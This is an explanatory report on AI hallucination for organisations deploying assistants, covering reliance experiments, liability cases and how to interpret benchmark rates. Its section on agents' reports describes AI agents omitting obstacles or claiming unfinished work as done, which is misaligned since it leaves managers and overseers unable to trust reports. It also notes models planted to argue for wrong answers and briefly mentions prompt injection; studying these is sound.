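Students who got feedback learned to distrust the bad assistant. Students without feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% may be due to chance. Another group saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer and no argument for it. Fewer than one in five of those without feedback switched, so the fluent argument for the wrong answer caused most of the switching among students who saw it.

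The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make things up, so it probably argued harder than a model that just gets a fact wrong. The finding about feedback is still serious for anyone deploying an assistant. A passenger who asks about a refund may learn the right answer only weeks later, after travelling, and a reader of a summary may never learn it.

In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues also asked students why their assistant had made false statements. Students whose assistant was always wrong rated honest error (5.7 on average) and deliberate instruction to mislead (5.9) almost equally as explanations. An attack and a hallucination can therefore look the same to a reader. Students could still spot some falsehoods when they knew the subject. On their first question, before the assistant had a track record, it changed their minds 84% of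 the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, study what they call cognitive surrender: accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. They used puzzles that test whether people think past their first intuition. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot that, unknown to them, gave either the right answer or a confident wrong one, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, participants followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. In another experiment, with 450 people, half received immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for right answers. That half rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals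 vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. This experiment can't separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback because participants received both together, but its result is consistent with Jones and colleagues' conclusion that feedback helps but is not enough.

These experiments plant wrong answers far more often than a good assistant would give them, and following advice that is usually right is sensible. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis. Even with the worst model, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 6.6% of cases. An assistant can therefore help its users on average while misleading some of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do, which may be far greater than the benefit of a right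 answer.

People's own accounts of how they spot hallucinations are less useful. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content as the main sign. But people can describe only the errors they caught, and well-written errors are the most likely to be missed.

A hallucination raises no alarm, and a standing notice that AI can make mistakes may do little to make up for that. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence and found that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. In one experiment, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Warnings about where a particular system tends to fail look more promising,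 as do links to sources, which make checking easier. But explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, because a person can do any one of these without the others. Most studies measure only the last, so it is unclear whether people who relied on a wrong answer never doubted it or looked for a mistake and failed to find it. That difference matters to anyone planning to use staff as reviewers.

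### Three cases and who paid

Jake Moffatt won his negligent misrepresentation claim against Air Canada. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the argument that a customer could have checked the linked page has since failed in a larger case.

On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. In January someone had typed the name of a publishing business into Google, and autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam". The overview began with "Yes", described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and falsely linked the business to a dubious firm. A second search six days later produced a differently worded overview with the same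 false link.

None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first one listed did not mention the publishers. The overview's claim was therefore unsupported by its sources and, on the evidence before the court, false. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered nothing substantial against it.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the system had evaluated the pages, arranged the results in its own words and added claims that no page contained. Google was liable even though users could check the links, because the overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check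 every link. It also noted that Google could have compared the overview with the pages, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

By the time of the ruling, the search produced a new overview with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google argued that this had removed the danger of repetition, but the court still issued the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court rejected a small part of the publishers' application.

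Commentators have treated the court's reasoning as new. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* calls the falsehood ordinary but says the theory of liability is not. Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) describes the decision as one of the first on who is responsible when generative AI is wrong. The ruling may not stand, since Nieuws.nl reported in June that Google is appealing (*Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid*, 2026).

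Deloitte Australia lost part of a contract fee, without a court case, over errors in a government report. An Australian government department had paid the firm about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of. The report also cited other works that did not exist and quoted a court judgment in words the judge had not written. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported that October. The department said the recommendations still stood. Nobody at Deloitte or the department had caught the errors before publication, and Rudge caught them because he knew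 the people cited.

In each case the organisation that presented the statement bore the cost. Courts similarly treat lawyers' filing of invented citations as a failure to check, not as an excusable fault in a tool. The Australian fireworks company, which relied on a general-purpose chatbot, bore its own loss.

Whether careful testing helps a company defend itself depends on the legal grounds. Under the negligence standard in Moffatt's case, an airline that could show how it had tested its chatbot might have had a defence. The Munich injunction required no fault, so careful engineering would have helped Google only if it had prevented the false statement. Three cases that became public cannot show how often such losses occur, and many customers with a claim for a few hundred dollars probably never bring one.

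### Whether this belongs in security work

A security specialist could fairly object that hallucination is a quality problem. Security teams have little time, and they need it for people who are trying to break in, including those who use prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). A language model can make any number of false statements. If each one counts as a threat, the list becomes too long for anyone to read, and serious attacks are easy to miss. Security staff are also the wrong people to judge whether a fare policy or a drug dose is right.

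Security work traditionally aims to keep information confidential, intact and available, whether or not an attacker is involved. Companies make backups to protect against fires and failed disks as well as extortionists. If an intruder changed the claim deadline on an airline's website from 30 days to 90, the security team would treat it as a serious incident. A chatbot that gives customers the same wrong figure can cost the airline just as much. Correctness is an asset too, and teams often under-protect it, according to Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI.

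The list still needs a limit to avoid dilution, and a reasonable one is to include a false statement only if a person or some software is likely to act on it and the loss would matter. That would include a wrong refund deadline but not a wrong date for the airline's first flight. The objection is also right that people who know the fare rules should judge the answers. They need to take part when the security team draws its trust boundaries, because that is when the airline decides whether the assistant may issue a refund by itself.

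## How to read a published hallucination rate

An airline deciding whether its assistant may issue refunds needs to know how often the model will be wrong, and will probably start from a published figure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate on the same test works out to about 57%. Yet Fable gets only about 12% of the questions wrong and 79% right, more right than any other model. Before choosing between the two models, the airline needs to know what each percentage is a share of.

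### What the testers asked and what they counted as false

In its original version, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions that an automated agent wrote from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each has one short, exact answer that only an expert should know. Models work closed-book, with instructions in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

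All of these choices affect the result. Hard questions raise the number of errors, and the advice to abstain probably lowers it. An assistant that reads the fare policy before replying has a different and easier task, so none of the figures predicts how often it will misstate a deadline.

Another language model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three published measures are:

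accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The formula for the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This reflects how readily the model guesses. A customer cares more about the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, which is i / (c + p + i + a). Artificial Analysis does not list this share separately, but it equals the accuracy minus the net score.

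### From the rate to the number of wrong answers

At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it gets 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrong. It fails to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, which lets us estimate the missing numbers. At most 55% of Carbon's responses were not correct, so at most 0.042 × 55% = 2.3% of all its responses were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, at three effort settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so its accuracy is at most about 66% and it got at least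 1.4% of the questions wrong.

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 450 to 660 |
| Wrong | 120 | 14 to 23 |
| Partly correct or no answer | 90 | 326 to 527 |
| Hallucination rate as the test defines it | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong ones | 13% | 2% to 5% |

Journalists often get the denominator wrong. The summary of Voss's article gives Carbon's hallucination rate as "4.2% of the time", which is at least about twice the true share. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to more than 100%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not answer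 correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. Subtracting that from the 54% it got right gives a net score of about 14, close to the 13 in the article.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0% and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. In their results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of the questions, more than it got right.

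### Which design each model suits

Suppose the airline's staff can take over any question the assistant does not answer. Carbon would hand them between a third and just over half of questions as hard as these. Fable would hand them about 9%, but it would give five to nine times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

The choice between Carbon and Fable depends on how much a wrong answer costs relative to a handover. Per 1,000 questions, Fable gives 97 to 106 more wrong answers than Carbon but 236 to 437 fewer handovers, counting partly correct answers as handovers. Carbon is therefore cheaper if a wrong answer costs more than about 4.5 times as much as a handover, and Fable is cheaper if it costs less than about 2.2 times as much. Between those ratios, the cheaper choice depends on Carbon's exact accuracy. If a wrong refund deadline costs C$650 and a call to staff costs C$10, the ratio is 65 and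 Carbon is cheaper.

Fable looks better in a design that checks every answer. If a program looks up each date and blocks wrong answers, most of the 120 errors never reach a customer, and the airline keeps the extra correct answers. This works only if the check is good, and customers are a poor check because readers in experiments could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

A published hallucination rate depends on the model's settings as well as the model. Carbon's 4% is for medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much working a model generates before it replies. The launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are for high effort. At launch, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026) that the hallucination rate had risen from 4% for the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to 11% for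 Carbon. Argon is also at 4% on the current list, so the effort setting is a likelier explanation for the gap between Carbon's two figures than a change in the questions. An airline that picked Carbon for its 4% and then ran it at high effort might get nearly three times the rate it expected.

### Right once and right every time

Artificial Analysis asks each question once. Jackson and colleagues defend this by showing that the net scores of a sample of models hardly changed over ten repetitions. But a model can keep a steady score while getting different questions wrong each time, which matters to the customers who ask those questions.

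Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure this and announced it on 24 November (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers gave every prompt six times to each of 18 models, which could not use tools.

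Their main measure is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model was right c times out of six on one prompt, the chance that four of those six runs, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items from n. For a prompt with five correct runs out of six, this is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The researchers multiply the results for the four prompts, so a single mistake in 24 runs cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

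| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on four repeats of a prompt | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be correct.

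GPT-6.2 Astra's figures also show that its errors are concentrated in a few prompts. If the errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but its actual score is 92.4%. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs and half from prompts it got wrong in only some of them. Comparing two answers to the same question therefore mainly catches the occasional errors.

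These figures are not hallucination rates. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and the researchers chose prompts that at least one model had failed, so everyday errors should be rarer. They also count a refusal as a failure, whereas AA-Omniscience does not, and this lowers Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points on the strictest measure. On text-only families, the nine leading models got all 16 right 83% to 97% of the time. Individual human raters solved 90.8% of the original prompts, though nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

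### Errors by the grader

Both tests use a language model as the grader, which can make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review a sample of the answers it had marked wrong. Fable flagged 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right or defensible, which is about 0.3% of all responses. This suggests the grader rarely rejected good answers, but the review covered only answers marked wrong, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

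Grader errors matter most when the hallucination rate is low. Suppose that a grader misjudges 2% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones (these numbers are invented):

measured error = 0.98 × true error + 0.02 × (1 − true error)

If a model is wrong 30% of the time, the grader will report 30.8%, which is close enough. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the grader will report about 3%. The difference between two models with published rates of 1% and 2% may therefore come from the graders.

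A grader is less dependable when it has to decide for itself whether a statement is true than when it can check the statement against a reference answer. The fact-checking company Lenz cites a comparison in which leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions in two reasoning tests. With that much disagreement, a hallucination rate could depend heavily on which model does the grading.

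The reference answers may also be wrong. Kelly and colleagues audited the 251 families that had passed their human test and removed 115, for reasons including ambiguous wording, inaccurate reference answers and variants that changed the task. A test without such an audit probably has similar faults, each of which can cause a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination.

### Questions that the model has already seen

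Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of later models. A model may then recall test answers without being any better at the questions customers ask, which would make its published rate too low. Lenz says this has probably happened to AVeriTeC, a set of fact-checking questions that has been public since 2023. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found that newer models remember some of the papers in a dataset it used to test how well models judge new research.

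Benchmark developers usually keep most of their questions secret so that models cannot memorise them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts. Artificial Analysis published 600 questions, a tenth of the original set, and compared results on the public and private questions for 86 models. Net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Memorisation should have raised those scores, so this is good evidence that leaked questions have not distorted this test so far.

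Test questions are not fully secret, because anyone who tests a commercial model usually has to send them to the developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests inside cryptographically secure environments. For now, most published figures depend on trusting developers not to train on the questions they receive.

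### How figures age

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the benchmark's release in November that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best net score was 4.8. By April 2026, the best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' list was 57%, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. Fable's net score of 67 is on version 1.1, from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version than on the original, so comparing a spring score with an autumn one requires checking the version.

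Other findings about language models go out of date just as quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study, published on 2 November 2026, in which Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. One of the findings concerned invented references, and the rate in the leading models is now at or close to zero. Widely cited findings may go out of date faster than others, since developers have a reason to fix a famous failure.

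Many figures are already old when they appear. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. In the median publication, the newest model tested had been out for 474 days at publication. The median was 218 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, and about 505 days for journal articles. Of the 2026 publications about models with an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. Faster peer review would help only a little, because for four in five of the journal articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the article. A team therefore needs the date of the test, which is often found only in the methods section.

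An old figure can also become impossible to check. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (2026) rechecked the 15 models named in its own study and found that ten were no longer available. Sometimes a model's name still works but leads to a different model. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

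None of this shows that a newer model will be better at a team's particular task. *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people who used older models to identify medical conditions did worse than a control group using ordinary means such as Google. Newer models may do better, according to the post, but somebody has to run the experiment. A newer model can also be worse. Carbon had a higher hallucination rate at launch than the model before it.

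### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a figure

Few published figures will pass every test below. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* reports that a review of 445 benchmark papers found at least one weakness in nearly all of them. A team should reject a figure if the denominator or the model version is missing, because the team can't reconstruct either one. Other faults are reasons to give a figure less weight. A figure that passes is good enough for choosing which models to try, but only a test on the team's own questions can show how often the finished system will be wrong.

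| Question | Accept the figure if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what? | The source states the denominator, or gives enough to work out wrong answers as a share of all questions | Reject it |
| Which model and setting? | It names the exact version and effort setting that the team will run | Reject it if the version is missing; retest if only the setting differs |
| What did the testers ask? | The questions resemble those of the team's users in subject and difficulty | Use it only to compare models |
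| What counted as false? | The source explains how it scored partial answers, abstentions and refusals | Don't compare it with figures from other tests |
| With which tools? | The model had the same documents and search as in the planned design | Don't use it as a forecast |
| When? | The test is recent and the same model is still available | Rerun a sample of the questions |
| Who graded the answers? | People checked a sample, including answers marked as right | Ignore small differences between models |
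| Had the model seen the questions? | Most of them are secret, or newer than the model's training text | Assume that the true rate is higher |
| How many tries? | The testers repeated and reworded the questions | Expect less consistency than the headline figure suggests |

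## How hallucination varies with the task and the setting

An airline might use one model to summarise complaints, answer questions about visa rules and process refunds. Published hallucination rates for tasks like these run from about 3% to well over 50%. The rates differ partly because some tasks are harder than others and partly because the testers counted different things.

### Summarising supplied text

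A model that summarises a complaint is given the text of the complaint, so this ought to be one of the easier tasks. Vectara, which sells software for retrieval and hallucination detection, runs a public ranking of models on summarising. For the version it launched in late 2025, it collected more than 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens, ranging from a news article about panic attacks to a reference manual for a processor. Vectara instructed each model to use only the information in the text and not to infer anything. Its detector, itself a model, scored each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the text, and a score below 0.5 counted as a hallucination.

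Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Larger models usually score higher on tests of knowledge. The order may reverse here because a more capable model has more knowledge to add and draws more inferences, and the prompt forbids both, even when they are correct. If so, some of the summaries counted against Gemini 3 Pro would be harmless to a reader who only wants a true summary.

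These rates are shares of summaries that contain an error, so the share of unsupported statements is lower. If a summary contains ten statements and errors fall independently, a rate of 10% per summary means that about 1% of statements are unsupported. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so Vectara also publishes the share of texts that each model summarised. Its chart of the best 25 models leaves out any that summarised fewer than 95%.

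The detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), partly from Vectara, proposes a different judge that uses examples of hallucinations people have labelled in other models' summaries of the same article. It agrees with human judgement notably more often than earlier automatic methods, so small gaps between models on the older kind of ranking mean little.

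### Supplying references

Hallucination rates are much higher when a model has to name a source from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers. They asked 26 models to supply the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier that leads to the paper. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web.

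In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in a published paper. The other 19 passages had real references and served as controls. An earlier audit by the same group had flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in published papers, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper on surgery.

The researchers looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes and reviewed the near-matches by hand, without using a language model as a grader. Of 24,518 responses:

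- 55.4% were fabricated, meaning that the title matched no paper in any index
- 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it
- 12.0% named a real paper, but no identifier led to it (one exact title of a heart study came with the number of an orthodontics paper)
- 1.7% declined to supply a reference

The overall figure includes both flagship models and very small ones. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, while the smallest model tested, Ministral 3B, fabricated 98.4%.

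The model often listed the wrong authors for real papers. Among references with a working identifier, the journal and the year were right in more than 95%, but the author list was right in only about half. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the rest.

| Model | Named a real paper with a working identifier | Of those, authors correct | All responses correct in every field |
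|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

A program that only checks whether a reference exists would rate these three models as nearly equal.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all its responses. But it declined 52.1% of the time, so it fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply (10.2 ÷ 47.9). The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0%, so a writer who accepts every reference would get a larger share of fabricated ones from Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough because the number of responses and the passages covered varied between models.

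These results seem to conflict with the Stanford retest of well-known findings, which put the leading models' rate of invented references at or close to zero. They can both be right, because writing a literature review is an easier task: the model chooses which papers to cite. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 1,000 papers and a model can recall 100 of them accurately. It can fill a review with 30 good references from those 100. But if it is given a sentence that needs one particular paper, the chance that it can recall that paper may be only one in ten. The chance is higher in practice because writers mostly cite well-known papers, but finding a particular paper is still harder than choosing which ones to cite.

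A review's author can also leave a sentence without a reference, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for one every time. Most of their passages may have had no right answer, since the original reference never existed. Models could still do well on those passages by declining or by naming any real paper, because the researchers did not judge whether a paper supported the sentence, so the 54.6% for the best model is generous in one respect. The Stanford result is somewhat reassuring for a team building a tool that drafts overviews. If the tool has a "find a source for this sentence" button, the numbers from Topaz and colleagues are more relevant, at least until the team connects it to a database.

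### Long professional conversations

Professionals rarely stop at one question, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. It used 950 opening questions, and a second language model played the user and asked two follow-ups. In the first three subjects, the model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim. A grading system then fetched the source, reading the full text where it could, and checked whether the source existed as described and whether it contained what the model said it did. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

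The second check catches errors that a quick look at the reference list would miss. In one case, a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and stated that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the reference answers should not change over time.

The table gives hallucination rates for two models with and without web search.

| Model | Web search | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
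|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Fan and colleagues summarise the best result as a rate of about 30%, the average for Opus 4.5 with search. That average mixes two kinds of rate. In the first three subjects it is a share of claims, but in coding it is the share of whole responses that install, import or call something that does not exist. A rate per response can be much higher than a rate per claim. If 30% of claims are unsupported and errors fall independently, a response with five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.7⁵). Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but most long answers would still need correcting.

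An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. A model might remember a guideline correctly but cite the wrong document, which would matter less to a doctor than a wrong dose. The grader is also imperfect. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. If it misjudged supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%.

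The benchmark is deliberately hard and both models have successors, so a current assistant answering routine questions should do better. The older results still show that a model's answers can look well sourced when a third of the citations don't support the text.

### Public facts that change

Voting rules, like an airline's fare rules, come from many bodies, contain deadlines, and change. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that American election procedures differ by state and often by county, and can change between elections.

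Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters ask. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The testers judged that errors in 5.9% of answers (roughly four in ten of the wrong or outdated ones) could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

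Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, the same kind of error that cost Jake Moffatt his refund.

Anthropic disputed the result, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. Either way, a team that builds on a model through the developer interface may not get the protections that come with the developer's own product.

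Other tests from the same year gave higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers to voting questions were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a Forum AI test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. The three figures are closer than they look. The study Nix describes has a higher rate because it counts incomplete answers, which may contain nothing false. Forum AI's questions went beyond logistics, and long answers are more likely to contain at least one error.

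A voter guide is longer still. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, collected more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that was not on the ballot.

Schaul and Duncan traced many errors to the websites that the chatbots cited, some of which appeared to be partly AI-generated. Comparing the answer with the cited page will not catch such errors. OpenAI has tried to supply better sources. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feed of registration rules, deadlines and polling places that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors. An airline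 can avoid errors in its sources more easily than a chatbot company can, because it writes its own fare rules and can decide which page is authoritative.

### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent usually writes a report when it finishes a job, and the report may be all that anybody reads. Suppose an airline's agent has to process 40 refund claims, but the file it needs for three of them is missing. It might report that it has paid all 40, which the log of its actions would show to be false. Or it might report that it has processed the refund claims and emailed the customers. Nothing in that sentence is plainly untrue, but a manager who reads it will think the job is finished. A tester who counts false statements would catch the first report but probably pass the second.

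OpenAI has tested for the second kind. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

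OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so their frequency depends on the product as well as the model. A team that connects GPT-6.2 Astra to its own refund software doesn't get those instructions and would have to write similar ones. It should also test its own version on jobs that cannot be completed. This is fairly easy, because the team only has to remove a file, run the agent and read the report. The tester knows what was missing, so judging the report doesn't require subject expertise.

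### What moves the rate within a task

Two questions of the same type can carry very different risks. The theory of once-seen facts predicts that rare facts are risky, but Fan and colleagues found that the rarest are not always the worst. In a separate experiment with short questions, they used the same wording to ask about real but obscure items, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about items they had made up. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and to give false answers about the obscure ones.

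Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains some trace of an obscure work, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about an invented one. This hypothesis fits the incentive to guess. If it is right, an airline's assistant is more likely to misstate the rules of a real fare that few customers buy than to make up rules for a fare that never existed.

Questions with a false premise cause more trouble when the model is given a long document. In *HALC-Bench*, the industry analyst Dilmegani asks models 204 questions about a metric that the document does not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided inventing evidence every time, while GPT-5.5 avoided it 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. Yet Opus 4.8 declined more than half of the requests for a biomedical reference, which suggests that a model's caution in one task is a poor guide to its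 caution in another.

A customer can also talk a model into an error. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over several turns and then take it back. The measure was the probability that the model still gave to that wrong answer, minus the probability it gave when nobody had pushed:

residual effect = P(wrong answer after the retraction or other repair) − P(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

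After a plain request to ignore the earlier pressure, one small model, Mistral-7B, still had a residual effect of 0.25 on one set of questions and 0.66 on another, where zero would mean full recovery. Deleting the argument from the conversation restored normal behaviour in all 14 combinations of seven models and two sets of questions. Repairs that left the argument in place, including a retraction by the user, a stronger system instruction and a request that the model check itself, did so in only two or three.

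Supplying trusted evidence worked nearly as well, raising accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9% even with the argument still there. That evidence came from the test's own answers, so the result is an upper limit on what good documents could achieve. All seven models were small and open, with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may resist pressure better, although they too base their output on everything in the conversation.

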